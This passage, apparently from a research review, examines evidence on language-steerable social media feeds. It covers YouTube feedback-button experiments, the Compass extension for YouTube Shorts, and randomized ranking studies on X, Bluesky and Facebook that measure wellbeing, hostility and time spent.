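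If 5% of people use a feature, identifying the would-be users in both groups cuts the variance of the estimate about twentyfold. A trial to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on those users would then need about 126,000 people in each group, instead of the 2.5 million needed if it averaged over everyone. Deng and colleagues found that their method could sometimes do as well as if they had known who the would-be users were.

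Meta wouldn't need the special method, because its pills-only group had the same buttons as the group with the full system, so people who tapped a pill can be identified in both. Until the first tap, the two groups should have had much the same feed. Comparing everyone who tapped, from their first tap onward, would show fairly directly how people are affected when Facebook acts on what they say. Xu and colleagues published only the averages over all users.

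### What a fall in dislikes says about welfare

People use dislikes both to complain about a post and to change what the feed shows them. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people try to shape their recommendations, 21 participants said they marked posts as "Not interested" to tell the algorithm to stop showing similar ones. Their reasons included ads and poor quality as well as lack of interest. Dislikes could therefore fall because the feed has improved or because people have stopped believing the button works. In the Facebook test, interface clicks rose while dislikes fell, so people don't seem to have given up on the controls.

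Even so, the improvement is small in absolute terms. Someone who sees 200 posts a day and dislikes one in 1,000 presses the dislike button about 73 times a year, so a 2.74% fall means about two fewer unwelcome posts a year. For someone who dislikes one in 100, it means about 20 fewer. The real benefit may be larger, because many unwelcome posts never get a dislike, since scrolling past is quicker.

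Dislikes also miss the moreish content in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, which may not annoy people until much later. If a feed removed irritating posts but kept moreish ones, dislikes could fall while people wasted more time on it. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues would need to report both session length and a later measure of regret.

A platform can also reduce dislikes without letting users steer their feeds. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) describes an earlier A/B test at Kuaishou, in which the ranker learned from signs of disinterest such as glancing at a video and moving on. Dislikes fell and satisfaction in a survey rose, so the two changes can go together. Better use of behavioral data may therefore achieve some of what written profiles do.

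### Companies choose which results to publish

None of the three tests measured general wellbeing, and each company reported outcomes that reflect its own concerns. The company behind the shopping app reported sales, and Kuaishou reported watch time, sharing and retention along with its survey. Meta reported dislikes, dismissals and new interests, but not time spent on Facebook, return visits or any survey of users. The fall in dislikes would mean something different depending on whether time spent fell, rose or stayed the same.

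Outsiders can rarely fill such gaps because platforms seldom let academics use their experimentation tools, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026). The main exception it cites is Meta's partnership with independent researchers on the 2020 US election.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. They found that 49% had recent, disclosable ties to technology companies, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. Research on the effects of platform design was less likely to have such ties than research on users who share misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that industry funding has biased results in many other fields, often without fraud, because companies support the researchers and questions that suit them.

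Selective publication is a more likely problem with these three tests than hidden company ties, since the papers openly list the companies as their authors' employers. All three papers present systems that the companies had reason to be proud of. A steering feature that made people leave sooner might never have become a paper, even if those people were glad to leave. The published tests may therefore exaggerate how often a feed that better matches stated preferences also improves business results.

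The commercial results are still useful. A company has little reason to mislead itself about its own sales, and it would probably have removed a text box that reduced them. If RecBot's figures hold up, a shopping app can follow typed commands for three months without losing money. A short-video app earns money from watch time, so it could face a harder choice if its users began asking to watch less.

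## Compass: keeping YouTube Shorts in line with what viewers say they want

Someone who asks a feed for fewer video game clips may forget the request within days. If they then watch the clips that still appear, an engagement-trained ranker learns to show more of them, and the feed drifts back toward what it was. Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, tries to prevent this drift by asking viewers short questions as they scroll and continually correcting the feed, without waiting for them to notice a problem.

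It is less clear how much of the problem is drift. The most relevant evidence comes from two studies of the buttons YouTube already had in 2022.

### What YouTube's buttons did in 2022

YouTube viewers can reject a recommendation by pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". They can also dislike a video or remove it from their watch history. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran on these controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a different one of these kinds of feedback, and in a placebo group it sent nothing.

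The experiment in Mozilla's *Quantitative study* ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 people, only 6,147 of whom ever rejected a video. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, each with one video that someone had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to them. If the two were too similar, the recommendation counted as bad. Comparing each control's group with the placebo group gives the share of bad recommendations that the control prevented.

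| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Bad recommendations were fairly rare to begin with. For each video that someone in the placebo group rejected, about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations were too similar to it. If the percentages in the table hold for recommendations in general, "Not interested" would reduce that number to about 20 and "Don't recommend channel" to about 13.

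Participants told Mozilla that unwanted videos kept returning. "Eventually it always comes back," one said. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* compares recommendations from the first week after a rejection with later ones and finds no significant change in how well the buttons worked, so they seem to have been weak from the start rather than to have worn off.

"Not interested" worked far better for simulated viewers. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) describes an August 2022 test with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on a single topic, such as right-wing politics, then spent 40 rounds using one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on the homepage removed 88% of the topic's recommendations there on average. Antitheism videos, for example, fell from 42% of recommendations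 to 2%. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video.

The automated accounts never went back to the topic, which may partly explain the gap between 11% and 88%. A person can drift, rejecting a video and then watching a similar one the next evening, and Mozilla concedes that such viewing may justify later recommendations. But the accounts also pressed the button again whenever the topic reappeared, which few people would do, and the two studies defined unwanted videos differently. To isolate the effect of drift, researchers would need two sets of accounts that press the button equally often, with only one set returning to the topic.

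Many people never use the buttons. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of YouTube users didn't know "Not interested" existed. Mozilla found that people gave 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched when its one-click button was visible, compared with 23 without it. Mozilla's figures leave out the heaviest users of the controls, whose numbers varied enormously. So when people give no feedback, we can infer little about whether they are happy with a feed.

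Since then YouTube has added custom feeds that viewers describe in writing, but the main Home feed remains. Videos watched in a custom feed join the viewer's ordinary watch history and may influence Home, according to YouTube's help page. Rijo reports that the feature disappears if a viewer pauses their watch history. It also requires an account, so it doesn't help people who watch while logged out, which some of Mozilla's participants had tried as a way to escape unwanted recommendations, according to Engadget.

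### How Compass notices a mismatch and corrects it

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that works on top of YouTube's existing recommender. A viewer types a short title, such as "scientific fun facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a rubric of up to five short descriptions of relevant content, which the viewer can edit.

YouTube loads several Shorts in advance, so Compass has time to check each one before it appears. A language model writes a description of the video from its title, tags, other text and three still images. Compass turns the description and the rubric into embeddings and compares them. If the similarity is well above a threshold, Compass treats the video as a match. If it is close to the threshold, Compass asks the viewer whether they want more videos like this one. A language model then uses the answer as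 an example to revise the rubric. In the paper's illustration, a viewer who wanted science facts says yes to a video about human culture, and the model broadens the rubric to include such videos.

Compass also proposes preferences that the viewer hasn't stated. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. Every so often it shows a summary of what the viewer has been watching and suggests new preferences based on it.

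Compass tracks what share of the past 48 hours' videos matched each "See More" preference. When a share falls below 6%, Compass searches YouTube for matching videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them as if the viewer had done so. For example, if only eight of the 200 Shorts someone saw in two days were science facts, the share is 4%, so Compass starts watching science videos for them until YouTube recommends more. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts a matching video into the feed at the viewer's next swipe. It also deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before they appear.

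Compass simulates viewing to make up for missing engagement with a topic, whereas Meta's Your Algorithm can stop fetching videos for a topic that the user keeps skipping. Simulated viewing protects a goal that the viewer is too tired to act on in the evening, but it can also keep promoting a goal they have abandoned, unless they notice and remove it. YouTube could also break the method by learning to ignore simulated viewing.

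Compass protects "Avoid" preferences less thoroughly, because it hides the unwanted videos without simulating any behavior to retrain the recommender. Compass runs only in a desktop browser, so the same videos could still appear on the viewer's phone.

### Ten days with 15 people

Barua and colleagues recruited 15 people through personal connections, nearly all aged 18 to 24. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version that let them write the same kinds of preferences, filtered out "Avoid" videos, and simulated viewing once whenever they created a "See More" preference. This version never prompted them, and they had to press a button on a separate page to run the simulation again. Each person used their version on a computer for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

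| Average per person | Compass | Same tool without prompting | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Watched videos that matched an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% | No |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 6.9% | 16.7% | No |
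| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 | Yes |

Nobody in the study used YouTube's ordinary feed, so the results can't show how Compass compares with it. They also can't separate the effect of asking people questions from that of correcting the feed automatically, because only the Compass group received either. Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the extra simulated viewing. The inserted videos, about three per session, contributed little.

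Prompting clearly helped people refine their preferences. The Compass group made 92 refinements, and the comparison group made one. One person in the comparison group forgot that the tool existed, and another said they couldn't tell whether their preferences were too vague. In 76 of the 92 refinements, people marked a video as a good or bad example, and they changed text in only ten. This is a promising way to address the vague requests that caused trouble for feed builders on Bluesky, since people could improve a description without writing anything.

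The study did not find the drift that Compass was built to stop. In the comparison group, the share of matching videos rose by about six percentage points per session, while the Compass group's share started high and stayed level. If both trends had continued, the comparison group would have caught up within a few more sessions. Compass gave people a well-matched feed sooner, but ten days of light use may be too short for a feed to drift back toward old habits.

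Three features of the study make the size of Compass's advantage uncertain:

- The researchers assigned people to the two groups alternately, and the groups ended up quite different. Five of the seven people in the comparison group used social media for at least two hours a day. None of the Compass group did. Heavy users may have stronger habits, and a longer viewing history for the tool to overcome.
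- The measure of matching is partly circular. Compass kept correcting the feed until its own software found enough matching videos, and Barua and colleagues then measured the result with a version of the same software. When they checked that version against participants' own judgments, it found 59% of the relevant videos, and 79% of the videos it flagged were relevant.
- People often wrote a preference after seeing something they liked in the feed, such as clips from *Malcolm in the Middle*. A feed that already contains what someone likes will match a preference written that way, whatever the tool does.

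### Complaints, and the missing measure of regret

Barua and colleagues asked people to rate how purposefully they had scrolled and whether their time was well spent, which was the closest the study came to measuring regret, mood or general wellbeing. Both ratings were higher with Compass, but the differences could easily be due to chance in a group this small. The Compass group also rated their control over the feed about a point higher, and this difference was statistically significant. In interviews, they said they were more aware of what they were watching and for how long.

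Participants swiped past 72% of the 506 prompts Compass showed, about 14 per session, and gave usable feedback on 16%. Most prompts were small indicators beside videos for which Compass already had high confidence. People responded much more often when its confidence was low, answering about a third of those questions. Ignoring a prompt takes almost no effort, so this response rate is tolerable, and participants found Compass as easy to use as the version without prompts.

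Their complaints were mostly about the matching. One participant got many irrelevant videos in the early sessions, although the feed later became "dramatically better". Another expected the feed to cover all their preferences roughly equally, but it didn't. Some wanted to choose videos by style or intent, which Compass handles poorly because it works from a brief description of each video.

People in the two groups wrote 154 preferences, 106 to see more of something and 48 to avoid something. Nearly all named a subject, a creator or a kind of content. The things they wanted to avoid included "ai slop", "ragebait" and politics. Barua and colleagues note that people rarely wrote about pacing, variety or compulsive use, even though Compass showed them summaries of their viewing. One participant was pleased that Compass still gave them "that nice dopamine rush of finding something good". Compass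 could therefore replace an hour of random clips with an hour of guitar clips that are just as hard to stop watching. That may well be an improvement, but someone who wanted to stop after 20 minutes would still have watched for 40 minutes longer than they wanted.

### Ten coins for an ideal news feed

Compass is based on the assumption that people's considered wishes are a better guide than their behavior when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues' study of young adults' news choices shows how hard it can be to establish that they conflict.

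The one-minute mock feed contained eight real Facebook posts. Participants then built an ideal feed by dividing their ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds. Half of the posts in each set came from low-quality sources: an unreliable news outlet, a conspiracy site and two highly partisan pages. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with a kind of low-quality post but then gave that kind one coin or none.

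Going by the recruitment figures, 34 of 38 eligible people showed such a gap. The researchers wanted to interview people about the gap, not estimate how common it is, so they excluded the other four.

The 89% is weak evidence that the conflict is nearly universal, because the definition makes a gap very easy to produce. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give two posts two coins each and the other six one coin each. Engaging with almost any low-quality post would then count as a gap. One coin also represents a tenth of the ideal feed, so a person who gives one coin to partisan posts and then likes one isn't being inconsistent. The stronger evidence for a conflict is that the coins favored reliable sources overall and the engagement didn't.

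When participants explained such gaps, they mostly talked about platforms. They said controversy attracts engagement, companies profit from it, and the most opinionated users have too much influence over what everyone sees. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many similar ones. These are reasonable explanations for why real feeds contain so much provocative material, but they don't explain what participants did in the experiment, where no algorithm was choosing posts for them. People may find it easier to see what a platform does to their feed than why they clicked.

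### Weakness of will or a flattering answer

A gap between what people say they want and what they do has at least two plausible explanations, which call for opposite responses. A person may sincerely want reliable news but find outrageous headlines hard to resist, in which case a feed that follows their clicks works against them. Or they may say they want reliable news because they aspire to read it but don't really intend to, or because saying so makes them look good. A feed that follows what they say would then fill up with serious articles that they scroll past.

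Kim and colleagues took the second possibility seriously. They never labeled any posts as low quality, so participants couldn't reject a category just because of its name. They also had participants build a feed for an invented person, which reduced the pressure to look good. Participants' earlier coin allocations were closer to the feeds they built than to a ranking by engagement. However, both tasks asked for a considered judgment about what a feed should contain, so someone describing the reader they would like to be could easily give the same answer twice. Kim and colleagues accept that people's true preferences may be impossible to determine, but argue that answers given after reflection come closer to them than behavior does.

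Matching videos made up 49.3% of the videos the Compass group watched but 58.7% of their viewing time, so people spent nearly 50% longer on a typical matching video than on a typical other one. This is a small clue that they meant their requests, since they would probably have skipped the results if the requests had been mainly for show. But many of the requests were for things like football, games and comedy, which take no willpower to watch, so we can learn little from this about people who ask for Spanish lessons or serious news.

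There is no such clue for "Avoid" preferences. If people can't resist the content they ask to avoid, they should linger on it when it appears. In the comparison group, videos that matched an "Avoid" preference made up 19.0% of those watched but only 16.7% of watch time, so people spent less time on them than on the average video. But these videos had got past a filter, and many probably weren't what the person wanted to avoid.

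A better test would let people privately commit to a restriction they can't undo, such as no celebrity gossip for a week. People who struggle with temptation have a reason to accept the restriction and to renew it when it ends, while people who only wanted to sound serious have no reason to accept it when nobody is watching. Asking both groups at the end of the week whether they missed the gossip would help show which requests a feed should enforce.

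Forgetting and changing one's mind are both simpler explanations than either of those. A reminder is enough to deal with forgetting, and it gives people who have changed their minds a chance to say so. When what viewers say they want differs from what they watch, it is therefore better to ask them about it than to override them in either direction.

### Who decides when to ask

Compass users can turn the overall frequency of prompts up or down, but the researchers decided what would trigger them, choosing the 6% threshold after pilot experiments. Participants in the Compass group had an average of ten preferences each. If about seven of those were "See More" preferences, as the split across both groups suggests, giving each one 6% of the feed would take up 42% of it. The 49.3% that the study reports may therefore be due as much to this threshold as to how much matching content participants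 wanted, which the researchers don't seem to have asked them.

Another threshold determined which preferences Compass asked about. It asked 104 questions about videos that might match a "See More" preference and none about videos that might match an "Avoid" preference. Barua and colleagues think they probably set the threshold for "Avoid" too strictly, and that people's descriptions, such as "memes", were very general. Participants would have had no way of knowing that the questions didn't help with requests to see less of something, which are the requests that someone struggling with a habit is most likely to make.

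Some of the preferences that count as stated began as guesses from behavior. Compass proposed 67 new preferences in response to likes and dislikes, and people accepted 18. Someone who taps "yes" to more car videos after liking one may be confirming a lasting interest or just taking the quickest way back to the feed.

On a live platform, the company would make these choices, and every prompt risks interrupting a session that earns it money. If it asked often about what people want more of and rarely about what they want less of, it would record few requests for less. A company that wanted to know what viewers want less of could let them choose when to be asked. For example, a viewer might tell YouTube to check with them after the fifth video game clip in a row, or at eleven at night.

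## Wellbeing when a feed's ranking is changed

No published randomized study appears to have given people a language-steerable feed and then measured their mood, life satisfaction, regret or compulsive use. In the closest study, Compass users rated their time as better spent, but with only 15 participants, Barua and colleagues could not rule out chance. Popowski and colleagues, who built Bluesky feeds by interviewing people, hope that describing a feed in advance will lead to more purposeful use, and they call for long-term studies to find out. Purposeful use tends to go with better mental health, but that may be because people who already feel well find it easier to use social media with a purpose.

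The next best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose the ranking. These experiments show how much a different feed can change how people feel, but not whether people benefit more when they ask for the change themselves.

### Experiments on real feeds

In 2020, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that these users then spent less time on the platforms, but that their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. The study was about politics rather than wellbeing. According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after that year's election, so users who kept the algorithmic feed did not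 have the usual one throughout.

Five later experiments did not need a platform's cooperation.

- Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active American X users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.
- *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment by Northwestern University researchers with 2,000 Bluesky users around the 2024 US election. Each person got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the most prolific posters.
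- For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts on X up or down if a language model found that they expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The experiment lasted ten days before the 2024 election and had 1,256 American participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.
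- Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. Their main results cover 664 people over six weeks.
- *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports the largest of the five, with 9,386 people. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension gave each of them either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives on the same three platforms.

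### Little change in general wellbeing

Three of these teams measured general wellbeing or mental health. In the table, a positive number means people felt better than the comparison group. The ranges for the X experiment are estimates from its published p-values.

| Change to the feed | What researchers measured | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | Life satisfaction | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
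| X's algorithm switched off | Life satisfaction | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Five alternative rankings, averaged | WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Toxic posts hidden | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

The X experiment is the most direct test of whether engagement ranking makes people unhappy, because it used a large platform's real algorithm. Switching the algorithm off made no detectable difference, and the range of plausible effects includes an improvement of at most about 0.03 standard deviations. On a ten-point life satisfaction question with a standard deviation of two points, that would be 0.06 of a point.

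The effect of switching the algorithm on is less certain because only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed. The range includes a harm of 0.10, which would be large for a change of this kind. These people had also chosen the chronological feed over X's default, so they may have had particular reasons to dislike the algorithm.

Neither result provides much evidence about steering. Like an engagement-trained feed, a chronological feed doesn't respond to what people ask for, and it also leaves out every post from accounts they don't follow. The experiment shows that one simple alternative is no better for wellbeing, but not whether a more carefully chosen feed would be.

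The researchers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the WHO-5 questionnaire, which covers how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. None of the five rankings changed the average score by more than 0.016 standard deviations. The researchers also asked people in the feed every few weeks whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They found no significant effect there either, though few people answered.

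Piccardi and colleagues did find that moving hostile posts lower in the feed reduced people's negative emotions while they scrolled. This is compatible with the other results, because someone can be less irritated for 20 minutes without being more satisfied with life. The researchers left mental health and life satisfaction for future work.

None of the three teams in the table measured regret about time spent, or reported whether people found it easier to stop. These outcomes are the most closely tied to the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in which a feed harms people by keeping them on it after they have had enough. A feed could reduce that harm without noticeably changing how rested or cheerful people feel.

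### Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues scored each post and comment with software that predicts what share of readers would call it rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid anything scoring above a third. Toxic material fell from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%.

Symptoms of anxiety and depression then rose compared with the control group, by 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and about one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale, which was 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points.

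Losing posts in general doesn't explain the elevated symptoms. The extension hid a similar share of posts at random for some of the control group, and their symptoms did not change. People whose feeds had toxic posts removed were also no more likely to report that their social media experience had changed. Their symptoms were still elevated in a follow-up survey at 12 weeks.

The researchers mainly attribute the rise in symptoms to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Even a rude post from a friend tells you what the people around you are arguing about. Consistent with this, symptoms rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who mostly used Facebook and 0.21 among those who mostly used X, but by only 0.01 among those who mostly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. People also rated themselves less favorably relative to others, perhaps because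 seeing others behave badly had made them look better by comparison.

The researchers estimate the welfare cost at about $158 per person. They converted the rise in symptoms into lost quality-adjusted life-years, a health-economics unit that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, and valued the loss using participants' own incomes. Because nobody paid or accepted $158, the estimate depends on both conversions as well as on the symptom result.

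An earlier experiment by an overlapping team, described in ProMarket, instead measured welfare by asking 4,120 survey participants how much money they would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts. More toxic posts made people 18% more likely to open the comments but had mixed effects on the price they asked, with some toxic posts lowering welfare. People can therefore want payment to put up with posts whose absence might leave them lonelier, an effect that neither their clicks nor their asking price would show.

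There are good reasons not to lean too hard on the symptom result:

- It is surprisingly large. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two experiments in which people left Facebook altogether for several weeks, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations. Hiding one item in 13, on computers only, had a bigger effect in the other direction.
- Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, fewer than half are in the main analysis. Dropout did not differ between the groups, which protects the comparison, but the people who stayed may not be typical.
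- The 12-point rise in moderate symptoms looks too big for the average change. If scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations would take the share from 31% to about 37%. Real scores are lumpier than that, but the average is the safer figure.
- The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the main survey of the first of two waves, so the explanation rests on fewer people than the symptom result does.

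The closest comparison also suggests no effect. One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up for several months. The WHO-5 score changed by 0.003 standard deviations, with a range of −0.05 to 0.06. Both results could be right, because people in that group could still find the toxic posts further down, and WHO-5 doesn't cover anxiety or depression in the same detail. A larger repeat of the hiding experiment would help settle the question.

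If the result holds up, it complicates the case for language steering, because "less ragebait" is the kind of request people make. A feed could follow that request perfectly and still cut someone off from what their friends are arguing about. But the participants had not asked for anything to be hidden, whereas someone who writes the request knows why posts are missing and can change the request. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labeling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. A user could ask for either in a sentence, if the platform's software can distinguish friends from strangers.

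### Enjoyment, hostility and time on the platform

The researchers in the Bluesky experiment measured enjoyment rather than wellbeing. Each week, they asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky." One of the four statements about the platform is that the person intends to keep using it, so the score partly measures retention. The published list of survey questions includes no scale for mood or life satisfaction.

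After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based one, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

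The source of the extra enjoyment is unclear. William Brady, who led the study, told Kellogg Insight that the diversified feed made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out users' influence. But according to the university's description, the ranking also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. Either change could have made Bluesky more pleasant. Participants also had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the experiment couldn't measure which feed people would have returned to on their own.

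In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people's experience got slightly worse. The researchers asked people whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from two rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Both brought in posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.

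The same five rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations on average. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this result on its own was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of 2.1 points. The rankings made people very slightly less hostile and the platforms slightly less rewarding, but did not change general wellbeing. Combining these outcomes into one score for a "healthier" feed would hide the trade-off.

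Switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on hostility either. People who switched to the algorithm did move 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views on policy and current events, but people who switched away from it did not move back.

Time on the platform is an even poorer guide to wellbeing. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people with the new rankings spent on average about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Reddit, but 11% more on X. In the earlier toxicity experiment, which ran for six weeks in 2022 with 742 users, those who had posts hidden spent about 9% less time on Facebook and more time on platforms that the extension didn't alter. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations with no detectable change in life satisfaction.

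### Why the effects should be small

Leaving Facebook for a few weeks improves wellbeing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This gives a rough sense of how much a new ranking could help, since someone who keeps using Facebook but sees posts in a different order would usually gain less. A new ranking could in principle help more than quitting, because it could remove only what harms people, while quitting also takes away messages from friends and other things they value.

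The experiments also reached only a small part of people's time online. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms with the extension running. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so the feeds on their phones stayed the same. Participants in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who were also recruited for their desktop use, estimated that they spent nearly two hours a day on social media. If participants in the Challenge spent a similar amount of time, the new rankings covered about 7% of it.

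Suppose that better ranking on every feed a person uses would raise their wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, and that the gain is proportional to the time covered. Improving the ranking for 7% of that time would then raise wellbeing by 0.007 standard deviations, which is too little for the trial to have detected, given its range of −0.04 to 0.03. The null result therefore rules out a large benefit from the change the researchers made, but not a worthwhile benefit from changing every feed.

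Turning off a feed's algorithm also doesn't unfollow the accounts it recommended. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's algorithm led people to follow more conservative accounts, especially political activists. These people's chronological feeds then had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A written request would have the same problem if it could only reorder posts from accounts the user already follows.

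These experiments also don't measure effects that spread from one user to another. ProMarket reports that people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, so the effects could compound if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

General wellbeing depends on many things besides a feed, including health, work and money. One WHO-5 item is "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", which reordering the posts someone reads at a desk could improve only indirectly. A feed that stopped them from scrolling past midnight might do more. But none of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge targeted sleep or unwanted scrolling. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to improve knowledge of the news.

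A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.02 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge recruited through more than a dozen market research firms and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, but got only 3,739 responses to its final survey. Measuring the same people before and after improves precision, but not enough to make up for a sample that small.

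Steering could have larger effects than these experiments did, because each person can ask for the change that suits them. The researchers gave everyone in a group the same treatment, so benefits to some people and harms to others could cancel out in the average. Someone who wants news and someone trying to avoid it would both have had news added to their feeds. But the toxicity experiment is a reason to doubt that people would ask for changes that make them feel better.

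### What the offer of control does by itself

Most studies of steerable feeds ask people how satisfied and in control they feel. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, tested how much such answers depend on just being offered control. They gave half the participants the option to filter out toxic political content on a fictional platform, then showed everyone identical posts.

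People who were offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, although the posts were the same. But those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't given the choice. They seem to have judged the feed by a higher standard because they had asked for a cleaner one. Alqabandi and colleagues suggest that some may also have given harsh ratings to "train" the algorithm. The hostility comparison is weaker than the satisfaction comparison because people chose whether to filter, and those who did may have been more sensitive to hostility in ways the matching missed.

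A follow-up experiment tested whether better posts would solve the problem. People who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than did people who saw a mix of positive and negative ones. Mildly sharp posts may have stood out because there was nothing nasty to compare them with.

Offering users control may therefore make a steerable feed look better than it is when they are asked about the platform as a whole, and worse when they are asked about individual posts, since people who have asked for something notice where it falls short. Popowski and colleagues saw a hint of the second effect when people who had been through the interview gave lower ratings to posts from their own first attempt.

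This weakens some of the evidence for steerable feeds. A modest boost from the offer could explain the barely significant gain in satisfaction among the Letterboxd users who tried CTRL-Rec, and the sense of control that Pilot's users reported. The evidence for Compass is stronger because both groups could write preferences, though being asked questions could itself make people feel more in control.

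Khambatta and colleagues avoided the problem by asking everyone the same questions, and Meta avoided it on Facebook with its pills-only group. A study of satisfaction with a steerable feed would benefit from a comparison group like Meta's.

A feeling of control may be valuable even if the feed stays the same. But the feeling might fade after a few months of disappointing feeds, and that can't be measured in a single session.

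Defaults also make users' choices hard to interpret. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice* reports a randomized online experiment in which the way a sensitive-content setting was presented affected what people chose. When participants could review the setting after browsing, those steered away from "Reduced sensitive content" by a default switched no more often than those who had chosen without one.

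Researchers can't hide a steerable feed from its users as the toxicity experiment hid its filter, because people know what they have written, but they can hide when the feed follows the request. With consent given in advance, a platform could have every participant write a request, apply it only in randomly chosen weeks, and ask the same questions every week. Participants would have a request in place throughout, so any difference in mood or satisfaction between weeks with and without it applied would come from the feed. Slower changes in life satisfaction would carry over from one week to the next, so measuring those would still take separate groups and several months.
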